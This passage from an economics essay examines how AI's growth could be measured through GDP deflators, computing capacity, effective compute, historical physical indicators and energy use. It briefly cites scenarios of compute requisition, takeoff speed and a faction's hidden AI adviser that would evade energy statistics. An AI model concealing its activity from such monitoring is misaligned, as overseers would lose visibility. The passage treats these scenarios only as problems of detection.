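Korinek and McKelvey use the island to explain why. The island exports far more each year but earns less and less per unit, like a country whose harvests grow while the world price of its crop collapses.

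### Up to four points of extra growth

Firms use much of the island's output as an intermediate input, so growth in that output raises US real GDP only to the extent that it leads to more or better final goods. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the measured improvement passes directly into final output. Under that assumption, US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

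A calculation with their figures shows where a number of that size can come from. AI services rose from about 0.23 to 0.54 percent of US GDP in 2025 while their output grew by a factor of 38.5. If nothing else in the economy changed,

index at 2024 prices = 1 + 0.0023 × 37.5 = 1.086

index at 2025 prices = 1 / (1 − 0.0054 × 37.5 / 38.5) = 1.005

Fisher index = √(1.086 × 1.005) = 1.045

The Fisher index gives a contribution of 4.5 points, but almost all of it comes from the old prices. A 16-fold price fall is too large for one yearly step, as in the example where ten years of cheaper computers arrived all at once. If statisticians updated the weights continuously, the contribution would be about 1.3 points. With Zhu's 40 percent price fall instead of 94 percent, even a yearly index would give about half a point.

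The upper bound is therefore generous, because it assumes that buyers value every improvement and weights the improvement heavily. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that mismeasurement of AI currently changes the headline figures much.

### If AI prices stop falling

Computer chips and the internet made workers more productive but still needed workers, so what people did with them limited their effect on the economy. This helps explain why Syverson and others found that mismeasurement was too small to account for the productivity slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey are concerned about the future. They argue that the limit begins to disappear if AI can replace workers.

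Transformative AI could also change how the market sets prices. At present, a buyer compares a new model with last year's, which does almost the same for a little more money. A firm that wants to replace an accountant will compare the model's price with the accountant's salary. The price of AI could then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI capacity would add directly to GDP.

The effect on GDP growth could be abrupt. Suppose AI services make up 0.5 percent of GDP, their output triples every year and their price stays constant. If the rest of the economy doesn't grow, they add 1 percentage point to growth in the first year, 3 in the second and almost 9 in the third. Central banks accustomed to slow growth and falling prices would have little time to react.

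Competition is the weak point in this argument. A provider can charge something like a human accountant's salary for an AI accountant only while there are too few chips to run all the AI accountants that firms want. If any company with a data center can offer the same service, the price will fall toward the cost of computing, as it did for the $20 legal memo. Prices would then stop falling only if computing capacity stayed scarce or the systems stopped getting cheaper to run.

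Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July, though its margin of error allows for a moderate fall or rise. But GPT-5.6 Luna, also released in 2026, cut the price of an exam answer to a tiny fraction of its level 18 months earlier.

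### Chips sold and capacity to run agents

Physical computing capacity avoids most of these problems because it needs no deflator. It also grows steadily. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

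The two figures are compatible because one covers all the chips in existence and the other only new sales. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and as a result the total was still growing faster than sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total will slow to the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

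AI chip output can grow much faster when measured by computing power than by number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips called TPUs rose by about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The H100-equivalent is itself a rather crude quality adjustment, because it compares chips by how many calculations they do per second. To produce text, a chip also has to fetch the model's numbers from memory, and large models run on many chips that must exchange data. A chip with twice the calculating speed and the same memory speed may produce text hardly any faster. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) therefore proposed an index that includes memory and the links between chips.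 By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when only calculations are counted, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

The difference between 2.6 and 4.6 is much smaller than the range of the price estimates. Physical capacity is the most reliable data series available on AI production.

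The growth rate of computing capacity is a poor milestone for transformative AI, because capacity has been growing by more than 150 percent a year since before anyone thought that AI had transformed the economy. Its growth was fastest in 2023. A milestone would have to be a level of capacity, such as enough to run one AI worker for every human worker, and the capacity required depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper-bound estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming models that need little computing power to run. The same chips would support far fewer agents if the models needed more.

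### Effective compute

Forecasters who want to link chips to ability use effective compute:

effective compute = physical computing power × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer can train an equally capable model with less computing. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate from Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for training falls by about two thirds a year. A laboratory that also triples its chips in a year can then train a model that would have taken nine times its original number of chips at the start of that year. The ninefold growth in training output in Korinek and McKelvey's study is therefore growth in effective compute.

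Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) uses this quantity to model AI takeoff. In the model, AI trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of the economy's cognitive tasks, provided there is enough computing power to run it on them. These tasks include some in chip design and software research, so AI speeds up growth in both factors of the formula. Davidson defines the length of the takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

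Suppose the second kind of AI requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the takeoff lasts 4.2 years. If help from AI doubles the pace, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the takeoff lasts 2.1 years. The pace of AI progress matters most in such a model, so METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is relevant regardless of GDP growth at the time.

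Nobody can observe effective compute directly. AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, so outsiders have to infer efficiency from test results, which raises the same doubts about benchmarks as in the price indices. Effective compute also has a new goods problem. If a new method lets models do something that older methods could not achieve with any number of chips, then no multiple of the old computing power corresponds to it, just as mobile phone service had no price before 1983. The 10,000-fold gap in the example is an assumption. Davidson's framework shows how the length of a takeoff follows from such a number, but nobody can work out that number from chip sales.

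### Early warning without evidence of use

Computing capacity responds earlier than GDP, because companies have to install chips before AI can do much work. Measuring it could also reveal developments that don't appear in GDP. In Kokotajlo's story about a government that requisitions the country's computing centers, sales figures would have shown the buildup of chips while economic growth was still normal, but not the government's takeover.

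Total computing power does not show who uses the chips or for what. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, but an American data center can serve customers anywhere. Computing power can also shift between users much faster than the total grows. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, and the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month. If AI is speeding up its own development, figures like these should show it well before worldwide chip sales do.

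A chip in use may also produce nothing of value. Measures of computing capacity count an hour of generating spam the same as an hour of designing a drug. GDP is a narrow measure, but it contains information about value that capacity lacks, because buyers pay for a service only if they expect some benefit.

The largest omission from measures of computing capacity is better software. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that inference output per unit of capacity rose 12-fold in 2025. Even if capacity had not grown that year, the same software improvement would have let AI companies produce 12 times as much at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2024.

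## Earlier attempts to judge economies by physical indicators

Economists have long judged whole economies by physical counts, usually because GDP figures did not exist or nobody trusted them. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) mentions a historian who estimated the output of regions of the Habsburg Empire partly from the number of letters people mailed. Physical data can also arrive sooner than GDP. Until 2005, the Federal Reserve based its monthly index of US industrial production partly on a survey of how much electricity utilities delivered to industrial customers.

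### Soviet machinery and the choice of prices

According to official statistics, Soviet machinery output rose 11-fold between 1927/28 and 1937. Western economists distrusted the ruble values behind this figure, so they started from the number of machines that Soviet factories had made. But to combine tractors and locomotives into one total, they still had to decide how many tractors one locomotive was worth. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron valued the machines at 1939 American prices, and in 1951 he published an estimate of a 5.3-fold rise.

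Gerschenkron also valued American machinery output at both 1899 and 1939 prices. Between those years, output rose 15.4-fold at 1899 prices (7.1 percent a year) but only twofold at 1939 prices (1.7 percent a year), according to Dikhanov (1999), *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*. Measured growth is faster at early prices than at late ones, which economists now call the Gerschenkron effect. As with computers, this happens because output usually grows fastest for the machines whose prices fall most.

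A Fisher index would show 5.5-fold American growth, but Gerschenkron thought there was "nothing meaningful" about averaging such different results. His objection largely doesn't apply to BEA's chained index, which compares neighbouring years, because prices seldom change so much from one year to the next.

The effect also appears in comparisons between countries. Soviet statisticians, using American prices, put their country's 1987 output at 58 percent of American output. Dikhanov calculates that a Fisher index would give about 45.5 percent, which implies about 36 percent at Soviet prices.

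*Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison 2000) compares several estimates of Soviet machinery output. Three come from the economist Richard Moorsteen, who valued the same output at the prices of three different years.

| Estimate | Prices used | Rise in Soviet machinery output, 1927/28 to 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Official (includes weapons) | "Unchanged prices of 1926/27" | 11-fold |
| Gerschenkron | American, 1939 | 5.3-fold |
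| Moorsteen | Soviet, 1928 | 17.9-fold |
| Moorsteen | Soviet, 1937 | 8.9-fold |
| Moorsteen | Soviet, 1955 | 5.5-fold |

Much of the difference between Moorsteen's figures at 1928 prices and at 1937 prices comes from tractors and other vehicles. Their prices fell by more than half over the period, while their share of the value of machinery output rose from 1 to 37 percent.

Physical counts also miss improvements in products. When Soviet factories replaced the Fordson tractor with the International, which was twice as heavy and powerful, each still counted as one tractor in a simple count. Moorsteen counted one International as two Fordsons. Harrison argues that cruder counts made Soviet growth look too slow, and that economists were wrong to presume the lowest estimate was the most reliable. A Fisher index of Moorsteen's figures at 1928 and 1937 prices gives 12.6-fold growth, more than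 the official figure.

### Targets in tonnes and rubles

The official Soviet figures for industry as a whole were much less accurate than those for machinery. They showed output rising more than 11-fold between 1928 and 1950, while the main Western estimates ranged from threefold to sevenfold. Western experts blamed the system of targets rather than simple fabrication by statisticians.

Planners set physical targets for a few important products, such as tonnes of coal and oil. A tonne is a reasonable unit for coal, but it causes problems when products differ. Suppose a factory must make 100 tonnes of nails of any size. Large nails take less work per tonne than small ones, so the factory makes mostly large nails. It meets its target, but builders cannot find the small nails they need. If planners set a target for the number of nails instead, the factory will make mostly small ones.

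Planners set targets in rubles for machinery and consumer goods, which were too varied for physical targets. To stop factories from meeting the targets by raising prices, they valued output at 1926/27 prices. Products invented later had no such price, so planners usually valued them at what they cost when production began. This let factories meet targets with less effort. If a new machine cost 1,000 rubles to make at first and 400 once the factory made it in large numbers, its official price stayed at 1,000, so the factory could meet a target of 1 million rubles with machines that cost it 400,000. Factories tried to get the highest official prices they could. Harrison found that planners noticed this afterwards but could do little, because their superiors forbade them to reduce results that were already public.

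A government target for AI computing capacity could have a similar effect. Companies could meet a target set in H100-equivalents with chips that calculate quickly but have slow memory. The reported capacity would then overstate what the chips could do.

High official prices for new machines also gave heavy industry too much weight in the Soviet total. In 1937, heavy industry, defense and machine building made up 50 percent of industrial output at official prices but only 35 percent at the wholesale prices of the time. Consumer goods, whose output grew more slowly, counted for too little.

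Steel output is an even worse guide to living standards. By the 1980s, the Soviet Union was making more steel than the United States, but an international comparison that Dikhanov cites put Soviet GDP per person in 1990 at about 32 percent of the American level. Even an accurate count of steel doesn't show what people got from it, because a tonne counts the same whether it goes into a tank, a blast furnace or a washing machine. In the early 1980s, investment took more than a quarter of Soviet output and defense roughly another sixth, which left much less for households than one would expect from the steel figures.

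### The Li Keqiang index

In March 2007, Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, had dinner with the US ambassador. He said GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable, according to a leaked embassy cable that appears in Scoop's *Fifth Generation Star Li Keqiang Discusses*. He judged the province's economy by its electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending. He trusted the freight figures because railways charge by weight and the lending figures because banks charge interest. Liaoning's electricity consumption had risen 10 percent the year before, and its official GDP had risen 12.8 percent.

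The Economist combined the three indicators into a national index in 2010, and researchers then tried to test whether it was more accurate than GDP. This is difficult because nobody knows what true growth was. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, used exports to China and Hong Kong from the United States, the euro area and Japan as a benchmark. A growing economy usually imports more, and Chinese officials do not control these exporters' customs records.

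From 2000 to 2014, Li's indicators followed these trade figures much more closely than official GDP did, though lending added little. After testing all 1,023 combinations of ten indicators, Fernald and colleagues preferred electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales. They also found that official GDP became much more informative after 2008.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about lending. They chose the weights for lending, electricity and freight that best matched changes in the night-time light that satellites recorded over Chinese provinces. These were roughly 60, 30 and 10 percent, respectively, according to *Qiang Ker-ching*, a 2023 article from The Economist.

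The weights matter a great deal when the indicators disagree. Suppose lending grows by 15 percent, electricity use by 1 percent, and rail freight falls by 10 percent:

equal weights: (15 + 1 − 10) / 3 = 2 percent

weights from night lights: 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.3 percent

electricity and freight only: (1 − 10) / 2 = −4.5 percent

China was in a similar position in late 2015, when many commentators thought its economy was slowing sharply. Freight and electricity were weak but lending was still growing fast, so Clark and colleagues estimated that growth was close to the official rate or slightly above it. Each of Li's three figures may be hard to fake, but analysts still have to choose how to combine them, and in 2015 that choice could determine whether China seemed to be in a slump.

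### What the Chinese indices cannot detect

Researchers have to convert an index of freight and electricity into units of GDP growth. Clark and colleagues did this by fitting their index to official GDP growth from 2005 to 2012. If officials had overstated growth by two percentage points in each of those years, the converted index would have contained the same error. Researchers can therefore use the index to detect a slump or boom that official figures hide, but not a constant overstatement of growth.

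*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve Board economists, makes a similar assumption. It combines many indicators but takes the long-run trend from official GDP. By its index, growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while official growth barely changed. Since 2020 the two series have moved together, and both showed growth of about 5 percent in 2024. This is good evidence that the official figures have become less artificially smooth, but weaker evidence that 5 percent is right, because the index takes its trend from those same figures.

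The level of China's growth is still disputed. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) puts growth at around 2.5 percent in 2024 and below 3 percent in 2025. The official figure for 2025 is 5.0 percent, and the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT estimates about one percentage point less, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026).

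### Services, trucks and a pandemic

Li's indicators suited Liaoning, an industrial province where services made up only about 40 percent of GDP. By the end of 2015, services made up more than half of China's GDP, according to the Lowy Institute's *Li Keqiang Index dead long live new Li Keqiang Index*. The article quotes the economist Nicholas Lardy, who points out that growing demand for health care, education and entertainment requires little or no extra electricity or freight.

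When services grow faster than industry, electricity use can grow much more slowly than GDP. Suppose industry and services each make up half of an economy, and industry uses ten times as much electricity per dollar of output. If services grow by 8 percent and industry does not grow, GDP rises by 4 percent but electricity use rises by only 0.7 percent.

Rail freight became less representative even of freight as a whole. Advisor Perspectives' *What to Trust?* (2016) reports that the railways' share of Chinese freight fell from 14 percent in 2006 to 7 percent in 2015. When the share halves, total freight could double without the railways carrying any more.

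*Qiang Ker-ching* argues that this gradual change did not ruin the index. If electricity use normally grows two percentage points more slowly than GDP, an analyst can allow for the difference and still learn from a sudden drop. The index failed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when shopping, air travel and the property market fell much further than industry, electricity use or rail freight. The money supply, which some researchers had substituted for lending, even grew quickly because people were hoarding cash.

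Researchers can replace an indicator that no longer works. Fernald and colleagues later proposed an index of eight indicators in *Is China Fudging its GDP Figures?* (2019). But researchers need some years of data to learn how a new indicator relates to output. If AI changed the structure of an economy within two or three years, the old relationships could stop holding before researchers had established new ones.

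### Growth seen from space

Night lights avoid some of these problems because satellites record them in almost every inhabited place, whether or not its government keeps good statistics. Henderson and colleagues compared official GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008 with the brightness of lights in images from US Air Force weather satellites. Each pixel covers less than one square kilometer and has a brightness from 0 to 63. Scientists had already removed moonlight, forest fires, the northern lights and cloudy nights from the data.

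An extra 10 percent of growth in light went with roughly 3 percent of extra growth in GDP. This does not mean that light grows three times as fast as output. The researchers estimate that when true GDP grows by 10 percent, light grows by about 11.5 percent. But satellites age, and countries differ in what they produce, so only a little over a third of the variation in light growth reflects growth in output. The best prediction of GDP growth has to allow for this noise:

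predicted GDP growth for each 1 percent of light growth = 0.36 / 1.15 = 0.31 percent

Night-time lights alone are a rough guide to economic growth. They explain about 28 percent of the differences between countries in long-run GDP growth. During the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's GDP fell by 13 percent between 1997 and 1998, but its light fell by only 6 percent.

Even a rough guide helps when the official figures are also poor. Henderson and colleagues combined the two:

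best estimate = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

They chose w to minimize the expected error. It was 0.85 for low- and middle-income countries with better statistics. It was 0.48 for 30 countries with very poor statistics, so lights got slightly more than half the weight there.

| Growth per year, 1992/93 to 2005/06 | Official | Predicted from lights | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
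| Myanmar | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Liberia | 6.8% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Burundi | −0.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Myanmar's government had a motive to exaggerate, and Burundi had a civil war for much of the period, so large errors in their official figures are plausible. The exact weights are less certain because they depend on the assumption that 90 percent of the variation in growth reported by the better statistical offices is real. If the true share were 60 percent, lights should get 74 percent of the weight in countries with poor data.

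Night lights are also an imperfect measure of economic output. Flares from oil fields produced about 31 percent of the light in sub-Saharan Africa in 2000. Henderson and colleagues note that making more steel adds more visible light than making more software. The relationship between light and GDP seemed weaker in rich countries, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Combining the two measures works because their errors are unrelated. Errors from an aging satellite, for example, have no connection to those of a badly run statistical office. But AI might cause both measures to err in the same direction. If law firms used AI to give twice as much advice, GDP could miss the increase because of a poor deflator, and satellites could miss it because the extra work gave off little light, in which case an average of the two would miss it as well.

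## Energy use as an indicator

Most of an economy's energy goes to uses other than lighting, such as blast furnaces, trucks, fertilizer plants and data centers. Robots that build other robots would need energy too. Energy can also be measured in joules, a unit that will be the same in 2100 as it was in 1800. Adding up joules doesn't require a price index, so the price collapses that make real GDP ambiguous don't distort the total.

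Riedel thinks forecasters should measure radical change directly. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), roughly one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output, so energy use has plenty of room to rise. Trammell wanted energy use to track the depletion of the universe's resources, but it does so imperfectly. Burning coal depletes a stock, but a new solar farm raises energy use without leaving less for later, because the sunlight it captures would otherwise be lost.

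### Which joules to count

Statisticians still have to decide where to measure the energy. Suppose a trip takes 20 kilowatt-hours of energy at the wheels. A gasoline car that wastes three quarters of its fuel burns 80 kilowatt-hours of gasoline. An electric car might draw 25 kilowatt-hours from the grid, and a coal plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel into electricity would burn 62.5 kilowatt-hours of coal to supply that.

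| Kilowatt-hours for the same trip | Gasoline car | Electric car, coal power | Electric car, solar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the fuel, or solar electricity | 80 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Electricity | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Useful energy | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A country that switches from gasoline to solar-powered cars uses more electricity but less total energy for the same amount of driving. The latest *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, is the first to strongly emphasize useful energy, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*.

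The choice of energy measure affects how much growth is recorded. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, world electricity use rose by about 3 percent in 2025 and total energy use by 1.3 percent. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) projects that electricity use will keep growing at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy use. Still, the choice of measure changes the energy needed for this trip by a factor of four at most, while the choice of reference year changed the dollar value of AI output in 2025 by a factor of about 125.

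### Energy and output since 1700

The Industrial Revolution would have been visible in British coal data well before growth in world output picked up around 1850. British coal output rose roughly 20-fold between 1700 and 1850, from about 3 million to about 60 million tonnes a year, while real GDP rose perhaps fivefold. Coal grew faster partly because it replaced firewood, although The Ideas Letter's *Reckoning with Growth* describes British GDP as rising in lock step with coal.

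According to *Power to the People* (Kander 2014), world output has grown more than seventyfold since the early 19th century and population sevenfold. Energy use rose roughly 25- to 30-fold over about the same period. Output therefore grew by about 2.2 percent a year and energy use by about 1.7 percent, and each unit of energy now supports more than twice as much output as it did at the start.

In rich countries, GDP has since grown without a matching rise in energy use. US real GDP was about 65 percent higher in 2024 than in 2000, while energy use was slightly lower. Electricity use barely grew in the decade before 2025. The US increase of 2 percent in 2025 was more than three times the average for that decade, when advanced economies contributed only about 5 percent of the world's growth in electricity use.

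This is partly because rich countries import goods that take a lot of energy to make. If an American builder buys Chinese steel, the energy used to make it counts toward China's total. Cars, lamps and furnaces have also become more efficient, and spending has moved toward services such as health care.

The economics writer Ryan Avent interprets flat energy use less cheerfully. He argues in *Was coal the low-hanging fruit?* that people once used new technology to harness ever more energy for their own comfort, and no longer do. If this is right, flat energy use correctly indicates that nothing since 2000 has changed material life as much as coal and electricity did. It also means that the smartphone and the internet barely showed up in energy data.

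### The forecast that computers would take half the grid

In May 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom, the columnist Peter Huber and the analyst Mark Mills estimated in *Forbes* that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8 percent of US electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed.

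If every other use had stayed constant, that would have required computers to use 6.7 times as much electricity after ten years:

required growth = (0.87 / 0.13)^(1/10) − 1 = 21 percent a year

This rate is not absurd for a new technology, but the starting point was wrong. Huber and Mills assumed that a personal computer with its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that the average user was online 12 hours a week, and they calculated a total of about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Those inputs give 624 kilowatt-hours. Koomey (2002) considered 200 watts more reasonable, which lowers the figure to 125. Huber and Mills also assumed 1,000 watts for every router, the device that directs internet traffic, although most routers used 40 watts or less.

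Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and colleagues concluded that the estimate for the internet was at least eight times too high. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) reported that office, telecommunications and network equipment together used about 3 percent of US electricity. If that use had grown 21 percent a year for ten years, the share would have reached about 17 percent.

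Growth was also slower than that, as equipment became more efficient. By 2010 data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO, an association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out computers in homes and offices, but including them would not bring the total close to half.

National statistics were already evidence against the forecast when Huber and Mills made it. Growth in US electricity sales slowed from 2.6 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1 percent a year afterwards, although internet use was rising rapidly and GDP was growing faster. Some of the internet's electricity use also replaced other uses, for example when people browsed the web instead of watching television.

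Mills defended the forecast in testimony to Congress by arguing that the laws of physics make energy essential to any economy. Koomey replied that firms can substitute capital or information for energy and still raise GDP. Koomey's answer is better for computing, because computers use so much more energy than the physical minimum that engineers can keep reducing the energy per calculation for a long time. The case for energy as an indicator rests on the same physics as Mills's argument, so it has the same weakness.

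### Data centers in 2026

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centers' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centers used 1.7 percent of the total. They accounted for about 70 TWh of the worldwide increase of roughly 800 TWh that year. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

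Their effect is much easier to see in the United States, where they accounted for about half of the growth in electricity use in 2025. The country used a record 4,195 TWh that year, according to TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026), which cites the US Energy Information Administration. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports the agency's later forecast of 2.2 percent growth in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027. US electricity use is growing about as fast as real GDP, after years of almost no growth.

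Data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project that they will use 11.8 percent, or 649 TWh, in 2030. They calculate this from planned equipment purchases, the electricity each device uses and the performance of cooling systems. The projection falls to 578 TWh if there are fewer installations, and rises to 782 TWh if AI servers run harder and use more power when idle. The full range is 521 to 843 TWh.

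Forecasts for later years are even less stable. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports a research firm's estimate that US data centers will need 194 gigawatts by 2035, 83 percent more than the firm had forecast seven months earlier. The projected fifth of US power is still less than the half that Huber and Mills claimed. The newer forecasts are also better supported, because growth in national electricity use has sped up this time.

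Individual sites have become very large. *Got a Computer?* (Mills and Huber, 2000) cited the software company Oracle's 13-megawatt campus as an example of the digital economy's demand for power. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 金融界, reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects now have a combined demand of 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. That is an average of more than 500 megawatts each, or about 40 Oracle campuses. The 50 gigawatts must include unfinished projects, since all the world's data centers drew an average of only 55 gigawatts in 2025. The IEA has used satellite images to follow construction at 93 such sites, and its data show that capacity grew tenfold in two years.

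### How fast data centers would have to grow

The weighted sum that gives real GDP growth also works for electricity, with shares of electricity use in place of shares of spending:

addition to world electricity growth = data centers' share × growth of data centers' use

A sector that uses 1.7 percent of the world's electricity and grows by 17 percent adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth in world electricity use. That growth fell from 4.4 percent in 2024 to 3 percent in 2025, partly because 2024 had intense heat waves. With swings this large, an observer could easily overlook a change of less than about one point.

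| Addition to world electricity growth | Growth of data centers' use needed in one year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 17% (the 2025 rate) |
| 1 point | 59% |
| 3 points (doubling the 2025 rate) | 176% |

If data centers' electricity use keeps growing by 17 percent a year and total electricity use by 3 percent, data centers will take almost ten years to add a full percentage point to annual growth in total use. If their use grew by 50 percent a year, they would add more than one point in the second year.

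Total energy use responds even less. Twenty terawatts is about 175,000 TWh a year. Data centers' electricity is 0.3 percent of that, or about 0.7 percent if fossil fuel plants generate all of it and the fuel they burn counts. Even with the larger share, data centers would have to use almost two and a half times as much energy as the year before to add one percentage point to growth in total energy use. Investors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The IEA found that since the release of ChatGPT, AI demand has not lifted the valuations of energy companies in general, though makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment have become more closely tied to that demand.

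### Six doublings

Energy is better suited to detecting a physical transformation of the whole economy. One possible threshold is 1 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Sunlight reaches the planet at about 174,000 terawatts, and Earth reflects about 30 percent of it, so

threshold = 174,000 × 0.70 × 0.01 ≈ 1,220 terawatts

doublings needed = log₂(1,220 / 20) ≈ 5.9

For comparison, world energy use has gone through slightly fewer than five doublings since the early 19th century.

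| Growth of energy use per year | Years to reach the threshold | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (the 2025 rate) | 318 | 2344 |
| 3% | 139 | 2165 |
| 30% | 16 | 2042 |

At a normal growth rate, energy use would therefore take many generations to reach the same threshold, but at the rate Davidson used to define explosive growth, it would get there within the careers of people working today. Which rate is more realistic depends partly on how fast automated factories could build power plants and more factories.

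The faster path would be noticeable without statistics, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If 1,220 terawatts came from nuclear fusion or from solar panels in space, it would heat the planet by about 2.4 watts per square meter, comparable to the effect of human-caused climate change so far. If energy use kept growing by 30 percent a year, it would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs less than 18 years later, so growth on Earth would have to slow before then.

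Christiano's test for output, applied to energy, would require energy use to double in four years. That means growth of 19 percent a year, about 15 times the rate in 2025. The effects of hot summers, recessions and accounting changes are too small to produce such growth. Energy use would also rise if the number of robots grew quickly while consumers spent their money on live performances, such as string quartets.

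### Transformations that use little energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of 8 billion people use about 160 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of humanity's energy use. AI as efficient as a brain could double the amount of thinking in the world and add less to energy use than an ordinary year's growth, so the change might never be noticeable in energy data. But if 8 billion artificial workers each needed a chip that drew 1.25 kilowatts including cooling, they would use 10 terawatts, half the present total, and the increase would be obvious immediately.

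The political faction's secret adviser in Kokotajlo's example would be even harder to detect. If it costs $1 million a day and a tenth of that is spent on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it draws about 42 megawatts, roughly 0.001% of the world's electricity. An efficient system that made important scientific discoveries could add just as little to energy use until somebody built what it had discovered.

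Like computing capacity, energy use misses improvements in software, and it also misses gains in chip efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, if AI data centers used 50 percent more electricity after a year, all of it on the same kinds of task, they would complete at least 15 times as many. In practice, people have moved on to harder tasks. Generating video or having an AI agent carry out a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Electricity data alone can't show whether the extra energy went to more tasks or harder ones.

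Economic growth from AI might not show up clearly in energy use either. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to GDP would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent, because most of the growth would be in knowledge-based services and in rich countries, where extra output takes less energy. This estimate assumes that AI makes existing kinds of work more productive, so it doesn't cover an economy of self-reproducing robots.

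Energy use can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Evans reports that cooling will drive 40 percent of the growth in useful energy over the next decade. In emerging economies outside China, about 85 percent of households endure high temperatures, but fewer than 20 percent have air conditioning. Weather can also hide growth. India's electricity use rose by more than 6 percent a year for four years, then by just 1.4 percent in 2025, when an early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

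Successful AI could lower energy use. According to the IEA, known applications of AI, such as better control of industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if firms adopted them widely. That is about 3,600 TWh, almost four times what the agency expects all data centers to use in 2030.

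## Machines that build machines: physical output as an indicator

Robots that build robots would need steel, machine tools and factories as well as energy, and governments already collect detailed data on all of these. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US data to estimate how fast such production could grow. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), finds that if machines could do all the work people do, physical output could double about once a year, even with no other new technology.

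### What each industry buys

Binder's main data are input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau now asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and BEA turns the answers into tables. The latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017.

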